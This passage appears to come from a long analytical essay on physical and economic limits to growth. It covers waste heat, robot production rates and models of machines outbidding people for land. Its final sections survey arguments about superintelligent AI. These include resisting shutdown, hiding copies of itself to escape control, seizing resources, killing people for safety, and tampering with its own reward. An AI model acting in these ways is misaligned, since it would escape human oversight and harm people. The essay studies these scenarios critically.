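These figures agree with Balbi and Lingam's result that growth of around 1% a year ends habitability in less than about 1,000 years, counted from the start of the exponential phase. The last column is almost certainly too generous. In 2013 Jérémy Leconte and colleagues used a three-dimensional climate model to show that about 10% more sunlight would set off a runaway greenhouse, in which all the oceans evaporate. That increase would add 24 W of absorbed heat per square metre, only slightly more than the simple formula gives for six kelvins of warming. Growth of 1% a year would add the same amount of heat in about 640 years.

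Balbi and Lingam also express the limit on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for ranking civilisations by the power they use. A type I civilisation uses about as much as a planet receives from its star. Type II uses the whole output of the star, some 4 × 10²⁶ W for the Sun, and type III the output of a galaxy. Carl Sagan turned these steps into a continuous scale,

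K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10

where P is the civilisation's power in watts. Type I is then 10¹⁶ W, and humanity stands at 0.73.

Balbi and Lingam estimate that waste heat limits a civilisation that stays on its home planet and keeps it habitable to about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, short of type I. The power this allows depends on the definition of type I. On Sagan's formula it is 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ W, which would warm the Earth by well under one kelvin. If type I instead means all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, and the scale is logarithmic from there to the Sun's full output, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ W. That range includes the six-kelvin level, 10¹⁶ W, so this definition fits the rest of the argument better.

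### Solar power on the ground and from space

Solar panels on the ground add little heat to the Earth, because it would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. The electricity they produce eventually turns into the heat that the sunlight would have become without them. Panels add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. Wind and river power are similar, since sunlight drives both.

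Mullan and Haqq-Misra allow for this by replacing the absorbed sunlight in the heat balance with

(1 − f)(1 − a)P☉ + f(1 − aₚ)P☉

Here P☉ is the total sunlight reaching the Earth, f is the share of the planet that panels cover, a is the ordinary albedo and aₚ is the albedo of the panels. If aₚ equals a, f cancels out and the panels cause no warming. Perfectly black panels covering about 40% of the planet would cause 12 K of warming and deliver 6.9 × 10¹⁶ W, three times what non-solar sources could supply for the same warming. This assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. Real panels convert about a fifth, so the advantage is smaller.

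Space for solar panels runs out first. On his blog, Do the Math, Murphy estimates that covering all the world's land with 20%-efficient panels would yield about 7,000 terawatts, and that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach this in 275 years. Kleidon gives a lower yield of 33 W per square metre, at which generating 10¹⁶ W (10,000 terawatts) would take more than twice the Earth's land area.

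People would run short of land long before that. Solar panels covering an area equal to all present cropland would supply about 26 times today's energy use. At 2% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in about 165 years, half the time it would take to cause six kelvins of warming. The panels' owners would presumably start with deserts and rooftops, but unbounded growth on ground solar power still threatens people and other species through the loss of land well before it threatens them through heat.

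Solar power collected in space avoids the limit only if people also use it there. Orbital collectors are sometimes proposed as a way to supply the Earth without limit, because they need little land. But a satellite that beams down power from sunlight that would have missed the planet brings in extra energy, all of which counts towards Q, along with whatever the receiving stations waste. Collectors placed between the Earth and the Sun would add no heat overall, since they would shade the ground by as much as they delivered, but that light would no longer reach plants.

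Particles in the upper atmosphere or mirrors in orbit could offset waste heat for a while by reflecting sunlight. To cancel 20 W per square metre of waste heat, engineers would have to reflect about a twelfth of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. After three and a half more doublings of waste heat, they would have to reflect all of it, which would keep the planet at a comfortable temperature but leave no daylight for crops.

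### Whether growth on Earth has to continue

The simplest objection is that energy use will stop growing. World population growth has slowed, and Murphy observes that growth in energy use has been weakening for about 50 years. He expects energy use to peak, perhaps within decades, and thinks it implausible that the economy will ever grow enough for waste heat to become a real concern. He calculates that 2.3% annual growth would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, and takes this as proof that such growth cannot last. Mullan and Haqq-Misra also plot a future in which energy use levels off at about three times today's and never comes near the limit.

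This objection is strong against any forecast that the Earth will overheat. It does not weaken the conditional claim, because a civilisation that stops growing has accepted the limit that, according to the argument, it needs. The dispute is therefore about what would stop growth. Human appetites may level off by themselves, but they do not limit the demand for machines.

Another reply is that the economy can grow while energy use stays flat. People might spend their rising incomes on music, medical advice or better software. Murphy's figures show that energy use per dollar of world output falls by about 1% a year. But output has grown by about 3% a year, so energy use has still risen by 2%. To hold energy use level, the world would have to cut energy per dollar three times as fast, and keep doing so.

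If energy use stops growing, efficiency can supply only part of any further economic growth. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the physical limit for white light. The rest of the growth would have to come from a shift towards activities that use hardly any energy. Murphy imagines an economy in which half of all spending depends on physical resources when their use stops growing. If output still rises tenfold each century, physical goods make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, which he thinks is absurd because one rich person could then buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

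He may be drawing this conclusion too quickly. Food has already fallen from most of a household's budget to around a tenth in many rich countries, and governments can break up monopolies. But his economic conclusion is separate from the heat limit. If physical use levels off, the planet is safe even if the dollar value of output keeps climbing. The danger comes from growth in mines, factories and computers, and an economy run by robots would have a great deal of that growth.

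Industry might instead leave Earth, as advocates of data centres in orbit hope. That would help the biosphere if industry really moved, but it would only postpone the end of exponential growth. Murphy calculates that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require the entire output of the Sun in 1,300 years and that of every star in the galaxy 1,100 years later, though light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Von Hoerner had already shown that settling other stars could not sustain a population growing at 2% a year. To make room, the frontier of settlement would have to move outwards ever faster, reaching the speed of light by about the year 2500, when it would be only some 160 light-years from Earth.

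### How fast an automated economy could double

At 2% growth, all these remedies have centuries to work. Human labour is one reason growth has been so slow, because raising and training a worker takes about twenty years. If robots could do every job, including building more robots, an economy could add workers as fast as its factories could make them.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), the best account of current robot production, estimates that robot makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Output across all types doubles about every three years, but output of arms, the most established type, takes eight years to double.

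Denain and Rivière then looked at how production grew when war suddenly raised demand for other products. Growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. A comparable shock could cut the doubling time for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months. The time needed to build factories, at least six to nine months even in China, would limit growth at first. So would the world's supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, which is now enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière still consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027.

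These are growth rates for one product, which can draw workers and steel from the rest of the economy in a way that the economy as a whole cannot. Ten million humanoids running on 500 W each would use 5 gigawatts, or 0.025% of the world's energy. Their number would have to double twelve times before the robots alone used as much energy as everyone does today, and nine more times to reach the six-kelvin level. Their mines and factories would also use energy, so both levels would be reached sooner, but the first years of a robot boom would barely affect the planet's heat balance.

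Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, but other writers focus on them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. It calculates how much of its own output an economy would need to reproduce all its machinery once machines also do the work, and finds that physical output would double roughly every year.

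The research group Forethought goes further in *The industrial explosion* (2025). *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by its researchers Davidson and MacAskill, describes three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without them, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. By analogy with living things, the essay puts the shortest time in which robots could eventually double their numbers at days or weeks. One reader objected that evolution gives no reason to think robots couldn't double faster.

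The economist Robin Hanson had estimated similar speeds of growth from history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that in each great era of growth, such as farming or industry, the economy grew 60 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size would cut a doubling time of 20 years to between one and four months. But his estimate rests on only a few eras, and their boundaries are partly a matter of choice.

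The biological comparison is weak support for the claim that a whole economy could double in weeks. Duckweed can double in about two days, but it floats in its raw materials and does not have to dig mines or make computer chips. The energy needed to make solar panels would also slow growth. A modern panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make. If an economy put all its energy into making more panels, its energy supply would double about every eight months. If it put in a tenth, doubling would take about seven years, which is growth of 10% a year. Weekly doubling would require a power source that generates the energy used to build it far sooner than solar panels do.

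A doubling time of one to several years therefore seems possible for an automated economy, though nobody has built one, and shortages of ore or land, or a lack of permission, could slow its growth further. Once such an economy used as much energy as the world does today, doubling every year would cause six kelvins of warming in nine years, and growing by 30% a year would cause the same warming in 24 years. Governments took 23 years to get from the United Nations climate convention of 1992 to the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the warming they were trying to limit was much slower.

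If the machines ran on ground-based solar power, they would need an area equal to all the world's cropland after fewer than five doublings. The climate would still be cool enough for farming at that point.

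## The argument that machines or enhanced humans will outbid ordinary people

The owners of the robots and solar panels could outbid the farmers for that cropland rather than seize it. Some economists think purchases like this could spread through the whole economy, until people who live on wages cannot afford the land and energy they need to survive, even while output grows fast.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, writes in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was the main limit on production before the Industrial Revolution. Population grew until it filled the available farmland, so land was valuable and labour was cheap. Then machines multiplied, workers became the scarce input, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If AI and robots could do all human work, factories could expand the supply of labour too, and land, raw materials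 and perhaps energy would again limit production. Korinek thinks computers, robots and human labour may then become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing.

### People and machines in one model

Economic models normally treat people as agents with wants and machines as tools that people own. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes both as absorbing resources to maintain themselves, supplying work, and multiplying when they absorb more than their upkeep requires. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business. A machine can fit this description without being conscious.

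The economy's output is

Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

where Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, Aₕ and Aₘ measure how much work each does, and T is an irreproducible factor such as land or energy. Machines absorb whatever part of the output people do not.

Korinek's "absorption frontier" is the set of all combinations of people and machines that such an economy can support indefinitely. If machines are not very productive, every extra machine reduces the number of people the economy can support. If they are more productive, the first machines increase that number, and only later ones reduce it.

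To find where the change comes, Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works through a simple case:

Y = T^α (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

Here α is the share of output that goes to landowners as rent. Each person needs sₕ of output to survive and each machine needs sₘ. Adding machines to an economy that has none helps people only if

(1 − α)Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

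The factor 1 − α appears because the amount of land is fixed. Doubling the workforce on the same fields less than doubles the harvest, so one more worker adds only 1 − α of what the average worker produces. The upkeep of a machine that does slightly more work than a person for the same upkeep may therefore still exceed what the machine adds to the harvest.

Suppose half of output goes to landowners, and the land supports three billion people when there are no machines. A machine then reaches the threshold when it does twice a person's work for the same upkeep. A machine that does as much as a person takes one person's place. If a machine does four times as much, the frontier is as follows.

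| Machines | People | Share of land rent going to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 billion | 100% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 100% |
| 6 billion | 3 billion | 56% |
| 12 billion | 0 | 0% |

In this model, the first two billion machines produce more than they use, and the surplus feeds another billion people. After that, the land is so crowded that each new machine adds less to output than it uses, so an owner who wanted a profit would stop adding machines. Their number can keep rising only if they receive income beyond the value of their work, which here means a share of the land rent.

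Korinek suggests several ways machines might get that share. They could start out with some property, or save more patiently than people and buy it. They could also go outside the market and use superior intelligence or force.

In this example, even at the point that is best for people as a whole, a person's wage covers only a quarter of subsistence. Land rent has to cover the rest, so anyone who owned no land and received no help would die, even though the economy could support everyone. Well before machines own any land, people's survival depends on who receives the rent.

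Korinek proves that if machines keep growing more productive, human wages and population tend to zero unless people keep all the property rights, machines have no use for the land and energy that human goods require, or human work remains essential to something machines need. The second condition is unlikely to hold on Earth, where sunlight can power computers or grow wheat. He also rejects the common reply that an economy needs human customers, arguing that machines can produce goods for other machines.

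The proof describes a limit but gives no date for reaching it. It also assumes, as Malthus did, that people have more children when they have more to live on, whereas people in rich countries now have fewer. The population figures in the table are better read as what the land could support than as a forecast.

### How enhanced people could become rivals

Ordinary people's rivals for land might be other people who have enhanced themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) consider two futures. In one, some people enhance themselves to superhuman intelligence, and in the other, autonomous machines reach it separately. They assume that the present social and economic system survives in both.

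Human intelligence now varies within a fairly narrow range. If people could buy more of it, the rich would have a strong reason to do so, because other rich people might otherwise overtake them. People who could not afford the newest technology would have to use technology whose patents had expired. With patents that last 20 years, the newest enhancements would be 1.8 times as good as theirs if enhancements improved by 3% a year, and 6.7 times as good at 10%. Faster progress would widen the gap even if everyone's abilities were rising.

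Korinek and Stiglitz compare access to human enhancement with access to healthcare, which some countries treat as a right and others allocate more by ability to pay. Life expectancy in the richest countries is two-thirds higher than in the least developed ones. Societies could choose to give everyone access to enhancement, as many have done with medicine, but Korinek and Stiglitz find it hard to see how they would avoid a divide between enhanced and ordinary people without acting in advance.

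They argue that once the gap between enhanced and unenhanced humans is wide enough, the enhanced are in effect a separate species of artificially intelligent agent, and a future of enhanced humans becomes one of autonomous machines. It would matter little to unenhanced humans whether the bidders for their land had human ancestors.

The argument that enhanced humans will outbid ordinary people is convincing about earning power but less so about consumption. A billionaire with a much better brain would still eat about as much as anyone else, and would want farms to go on existing. Competition with enhanced people would be as severe as with machines only if they also multiplied quickly or replaced their bodies with something that runs on electricity. They might also feel some loyalty to unenhanced relatives, which could matter more to them than price.

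### The stages of the race

Korinek and Stiglitz expect the competition for resources to begin well for most people. AI agents at first need things that people hardly want, such as silicon, so they have little effect on the price of food or housing. People as a whole gain from cheap goods and from trade. Those whose work or property is useful for building AI do very well, while those whose skills have lost their value already see their incomes fall.

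As the agents multiply and improve, they compete for land and energy and drive up prices. This happens because computing power per dollar has roughly doubled every two years, while the resources a human body needs have hardly changed. In the last stage, unenhanced humans cut their consumption until their numbers fall.

The population could shrink without people starving, if enough couples decide that they cannot afford the space and education they would want for a family. A shrinking population would not be enough to show that machines are outbidding people, because births have already fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, where food is cheap. Better evidence would be rents and energy prices rising faster than the incomes of people who say they want more children.

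In a footnote, Korinek and Stiglitz allow that machines might overcome each shortage in turn, since people use only about 0.1% of the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. The share is closer to 0.01%, which leaves room for about three more doublings of energy use than their figure implies. Those extra doublings would take more than a century at 2% growth a year, but only about three years if an automated economy doubled its energy use annually.

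### What growth does to wages and rents

Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, uses a simpler formula to ask how far wages could fall. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he considers artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. Adding such machines to the economy is like adding workers. He writes output as

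Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where L is all labour, human or machine, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

wage = aY/L

The rent on a unit of land is likewise

rent = cY/W

Barnett gives no values for the exponents, so this example assumes that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, which gives landowners a tenth of all income. If labour and capital both grow 100-fold while land and technology stay the same, output rises by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63. The wage falls by 37%, to 63 ÷ 100 = 0.63 of its original level, and land rent rises 63-fold.

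Dividing one formula by the other gives the amount of land a wage can rent:

wage/rent = (a/c)(W/L)

A and K cancel out. A wage is now enough to rent only one hundredth as much land as before, and no general improvement in technology can change that. If A rose by 58%, wages would return to their old level, but rent would be 100 times its old level. With A unchanged, all human wages together would be enough to rent about 6% of the land, while crops currently cover about 12% of the world's ice-free land.

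Technology can increase how much food each hectare yields. If land were the only cost of food and yields doubled, a wage would buy one fiftieth as much food as before instead of one hundredth. Yields would have to rise 100-fold for a wage to buy as much food as before. Cereal yields have only about tripled since 1961. But a solar panel captures about sixty times the energy that crops store on the same area, so food made with electricity might eventually provide much of the increase needed.

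Land is only part of the cost of food, along with labour, machinery and fertiliser. In this example, labour and capital become cheap relative to land. In Barnett's formula, food is part of Y, so a wage would buy 37% less of it. The true loss depends on how easily farmers can substitute other inputs for land.

How far wages fall in general also depends on how easily producers can replace land with other inputs. Barnett's formula implies that when the price of land doubles relative to other inputs, producers use half as much land per unit of those inputs. If they could use only 29% less, the same 100-fold growth would lower wages by 99%, and landowners' share of income would rise from 10% to 92%. Korinek and Stiglitz also note that land's share of income grows when land is hard to replace. They add that inventors would then concentrate on making land more productive, which would offset some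 of the fall in wages.

With the original formula and exponents, wages fall slowly. Labour and capital would have to grow ten-billionfold to cut wages by 90%. If energy use grew in step with labour and capital, waste heat would reach the six-kelvin level after 500-fold growth, when wages had fallen by only 46%. A 46% fall would still be a disaster for the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, but most workers in rich countries would remain far above subsistence. The prediction that wages everywhere will fall below subsistence therefore depends on land being harder to replace than the formula implies, or on a much larger share of income going to land.

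Wages could also fall sharply for a time because capital is short. Barnett points out that the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. With the exponents above, wages would fall by 84% if the number of workers, human and machine, rose 100-fold before anyone built more factories or roads. But AGI could also speed up invention and construction, and he thinks wages may well rise for many years after it arrives.

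He does not expect this to last, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When invention slows, adding workers to the same land will lower wages again, as it did before the Industrial Revolution. In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because people die and labour becomes scarce. Machines that need less energy than a human body can keep wages below that level. Barnett adds that comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, guarantees people some work but not a wage they can live on.

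He puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These odds are his judgement, not derived from the formula. The 20-year figure cannot depend much on the physical limits of technology, which he says are still far away. It depends more on machines multiplying before capital and invention catch up.

Barnett's prediction is about wages, and he remains broadly optimistic about human welfare. People could live well on investments, government payments or charity even if nobody would pay a living wage for their work. He warns that they could lose this wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and would then have no living wage to fall back on.

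There is also a case in which cheap machines lower the rent on scarce things. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, considers an economy where people buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply and everything else. The rent on the fixed good is

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

where p is its price, S is its supply, M is the economy's stock of other resources, and qX is total spending on the automated good. The constants β and γ measure how much people value the fixed good and everything else. Rent rises only if spending on the automated good falls. If its price drops tenfold and people buy twenty times as much, they spend twice as much on it and have less left to bid for land.

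This corrects the claim that automation always makes land more expensive, but it applies mainly to people bidding against each other, for instance for houses, because Song's automated good takes no land to produce. If a data centre needs the same field as a farmer, rising demand for the data centre's services can push up the price of the field.

### An economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson gives the most detailed description of what a society with subsistence wages might be like. He imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer. He calls such a copy an em, short for emulation. An em can do the original person's job, and anyone with the hardware and permission can copy it in moments.

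Hanson expects that once about a thousand people have been scanned and their copies can compete for the same jobs, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Anyone who asks for more would lose the job to another copy. Most ems would therefore work for at least half their waking hours and barely afford to exist, although their virtual surroundings may be beautiful and free of hunger or pain.

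Ordinary humans cannot earn a living in this economy, so they have to retire. Hanson explains in the book's *Introduction* that most live comfortably on their investments, far from the crowded cities where the ems work. He compares them to today's pensioners, whom people rarely rob or kill even though they no longer work. The institutions that keep peace among the powerful also protect the weak. Bryan Caplan, another economist, reports on Econlib that he and Hanson agree that humans may stay well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to subsist.

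Hanson expects humans' total wealth to rise fast even as their share of all wealth falls. As they grew richer, people would have more of the goods that factories can multiply. But the supply of land is fixed, so how much of it they could buy would depend on their share of wealth. People who own 1% of all wealth cannot outbid the owners of the other 99%, however rich they are by today's standards. In Hanson's scenario, humans are safe as long as the ems do not want the countryside, and he told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that ems would leave it to them "at least for a while".

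In Hanson's scenario, the economy of ems (emulated human brains) doubles about every month, and their era may last only a year or two. He expects ems to run on very efficient hardware. But once they used as much energy as the world does today, nine more monthly doublings would produce enough waste heat to warm the Earth by six kelvin, and investments would do little to protect retired humans from that.

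### How people could keep a share

The gains from automation are large enough to compensate those who lose by it. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that when one more machine enters the economy, the wages lost by existing workers exactly equal the extra income of those who own the other inputs. The machine's own output is an additional gain. If a government can tax away the owners' extra income, it can therefore repay the workers in full and still leave a surplus.

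Land rent is the easiest part of that windfall to tax without doing harm. A tax on unimproved land doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas a heavy tax on factories discourages people from building them. In the example with Barnett's formula, total land rent would be more than ten times the wages people earned at the start, and a tax of about 3.5% on that rent would replace all the lost wages.

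A share of the rent also protects people against rising land prices. Anyone who receives 12% of all land rent can rent 12% of the land, if it is of average quality, whatever the price. About 12% of land is now under crops, though cropland is better than average and would cost more.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect taxes on rent to become more valuable as income from labour shrinks. They would extend these taxes to radio spectrum, satellite orbits and deposits of rare earths. They acknowledge that governments use them much less than economic theory recommends. The value of land is hard to separate from the value of what people have built on it, and political resistance is strong.

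The money could pay for the subsistence incomes that Korinek proposes. Such an income would have to follow the cost of food, housing and energy. If a government linked it to average prices, cheap software and robots could hold the average down while food became unaffordable.

Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest giving people land and energy directly, as a kind of human "reservation". People would own some of the scarce resources but could not sell them to AI agents, so rising prices would not stop them from using what they had. Because energy is used up, they would need a permanent right to a flow of it. The ban on selling matters because the agents may be more patient than people and earn higher returns, so they could make offers that are hard to refuse.

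Most people own no farmland, so a ban on sales would not help them unless a government first gave them some. The ban would also have to cover very long leases, which are nearly equivalent to sales. Native American reservations are a discouraging precedent. In 1887 the United States began to divide them into private plots that owners could not sell for 25 years. Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. The government sold much of it to settlers as surplus, and many owners lost their plots through sales or unpaid taxes once the protection ended.

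Taxing land and human consumption may not be enough if AI systems own most of the capital and spend its output on their own goals. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI's capital to a growing tree that people can harvest. If they take too much now, there is less to take later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate on the capital each year is

τ = 1 − β

where β is how much people value next year's welfare relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. Under other plausible assumptions about how much people value extra consumption, it rises to about 11%.

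This model leaves out land and waste heat. In it, a low tax is an investment, because it lets the AI's capital grow and provide more for people later. If the growing capital also takes farmland or heats the planet, waiting does harm that the formula omits, and the right tax may be much higher. The tax also works only if the government can still make the AI pay it.

Hanson prefers insurance that people buy in advance. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he proposes splitting funds of shares, bonds and property into two kinds of asset. Workers would buy the kind that keeps its value only if automation suddenly takes most jobs. Investors who think the risk is small would buy the other kind, which keeps its value only if this does not happen. He estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk costs about $300 a year.

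That price covers only one year's wages. To replace a $30,000 income permanently at a 4% return, a worker would need $750,000, and insuring that sum would cost $7,500 a year, a quarter of the wage. If automation made the economy boom, the funds might soar in value, which would lower the cost. Even then, the poorest workers, who are closest to subsistence, could hardly afford it.

Governments and developers can also try to steer technology towards tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek gives intelligent assistants as an example. Steering could keep wages up for some time, but probably not once machines can do the whole job more cheaply. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that anyone could halt AI altogether, since a graduate student in a garage might build the decisive system. Korinek and Lockwood list steering among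 the preparations for a world without work, alongside public investment funds and giving everyone a stake in AI companies. The public could build up those holdings while most people still earned wages.

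## The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would take what people need

Taxes, public shareholdings and bans on selling land would not restrain a superintelligence that could ignore every court and army. Researchers who worry about such a system expect it to take land, energy and materials without paying, even if it felt no hostility toward the people who depended on them.

Their argument has five premises:

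1. A superintelligence could have almost any goal.
2. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources.
3. Some goals are never fully achieved, so there is always a use for more.
4. People and the rest of the biosphere occupy, use and consist of resources that would serve such a goal.
5. A superintelligence could take those resources, and people could not stop it.

If all five are true and the system's goal gives no weight to living things, it would use up what people need to live. "Goal" here means only the result that a system's choices tend to bring about, so the system need not be conscious or feel any desire.

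Philosophers call premise 1 the orthogonality thesis. Premise 2 is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Because premise 1 is about what is possible, the five premises show at most that a superintelligence could be deadly. How likely that is depends on which goals developers actually produce, and much of the dispute is about those goals.

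### From the chess robot to the paperclip factory

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He used "drives" to mean tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot built only to play chess. If sufficiently intelligent, the robot would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also break into other machines and copy itself. The same reasoning applies to acquiring space, time, free energy and matter, because nearly every goal is easier to reach with more of them.

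Omohundro expected such systems' preferences to become more consistent over time. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles for ever, wasting energy by its own standards. A system that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

In 2012 Nick Bostrom stated two separate theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence, which he treated as skill at finding means to an end, does not determine what the end is. The instrumental convergence thesis, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

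Bostrom's best-known example, which he developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an AI that runs a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Since no number of paperclips is enough, the AI converts the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips and the machinery to make them. The goal becomes deadly only when the system pursuing it is powerful enough.

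Limiting an AI's goal might not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom considered an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep building sensors and computers to check. Designers could allow a margin of error and ask for only 95% confidence, but he warned that the AI might still choose an extravagant plan if nothing in the goal ruled one out.

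Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers could not choose a superintelligence's goal. Engineers train modern AIs instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot reliably predict or control what the AIs end up pursuing. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book, describes a superintelligence that cares about perhaps ten million strange things, none of them best achieved by letting people live freely. This makes premise 3 easier to satisfy than in Bostrom's example, because only one of those preferences has to be insatiable. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built a superintelligence using methods like today's.

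### How people could die without being hated

To get more energy, a system might begin by covering farmland with solar panels, which yield far more energy than crops. A Dyson swarm, a vast group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would leave the Earth dark and frozen if it captured nearly all the Sun's light and its builders left no gap for the Earth.

Heat from a superintelligence's power plants could kill people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that factories could copy themselves across the floor of shallow seas and run on the fusion of hydrogen from the water. Machines can work at temperatures that kill people and crops, so the superintelligence might let waste heat warm the oceans and the air far beyond what people can survive.

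Living things are also made of useful matter. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI doesn't have to love or hate you, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". But living matter would supply little energy as fuel. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that all life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. At Kleidon's figure of 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, burning it all would release 2.1 × 10²² joules, about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 35 hours. Human bodies contain roughly one part in 9,000 of that carbon.

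That fuel could still matter to a system that needed energy quickly, because it equals 34 years of technology's present energy use. Living matter is a convenient source of carbon but not an essential one, since the air holds more, though extracting it takes energy. A superintelligence with long-term plans would have a much stronger reason to want the land and sunlight that living things use than their bodies.

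An indifferent superintelligence might also see people as a threat. They might try to switch it off or bomb its factories. Anyone who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might compete with the first for everything it wanted.

Safety is a separate motive from resources, though either could lead to the same deaths. A system that had moved most of its industry into space might have little use for the Earth's farmland. It could still be threatened by a rival or by people shutting it down, as could a system with a modest goal, because either could keep it from achieving its goal. The danger from rivals also comes early. According to If Anyone Builds It, a young superintelligence could not know how soon someone would build the next one, which might force it to act before it was ready.

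But a system could make itself safe without killing anyone, by destroying the factories that make advanced computer chips and preventing people from rebuilding them. If Anyone Builds It itself mentions that a system's lead might be so large that no later superintelligence could cause it even slight inconvenience. The argument for killing people anyway is that it would be quicker and more certain. That may be reason enough for a system that places no value at all on their lives, but once it had disarmed them, even a small concern for them could be enough for it to spare them.

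### Whether it could take the resources

*If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI gradually escaping human control. The AI hides copies of itself, for example in a solar-powered trailer in a desert, and hires people for small tasks that each look innocent on their own. It builds supply chains that need no human help, and conceals what it is doing until nobody can interfere.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, describes three ways AI might gain enough power to do so. It might be far more capable than people at tasks such as persuasion and weapons design. A less capable system might have enough copies to win by cooperating. People might also hand control to AI, for example if armies let it control their drones.

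Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, doubts that intelligence alone brings so much power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations. Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years.

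This is a good reason to doubt that one AI slightly cleverer than a person could overpower everyone, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large population of AIs could. Grace herself guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. People could still limit AIs' power by refusing them property, legal rights and important jobs, but there is economic pressure to grant these things, because an AI with more authority can do more work for its owner.

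### An agent that protects its own reward

Omohundro noticed that a badly designed chess robot might cheat. If its goal were to maximize a count of its wins stored in a memory register, it could increase the count without playing any chess. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as what they wanted to happen in the world.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a reward signal cannot convey such a goal unambiguously. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions, observes the results and receives a number called a reward. The agent learns which actions bring more reward and chooses those.

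In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the problem with a magic box that displays how good the world is, from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so a poor measure of what is good cannot be the cause of any failure. All of the agent's past rewards fit two explanations, that they matched the number on the box and that they matched the number the camera saw.

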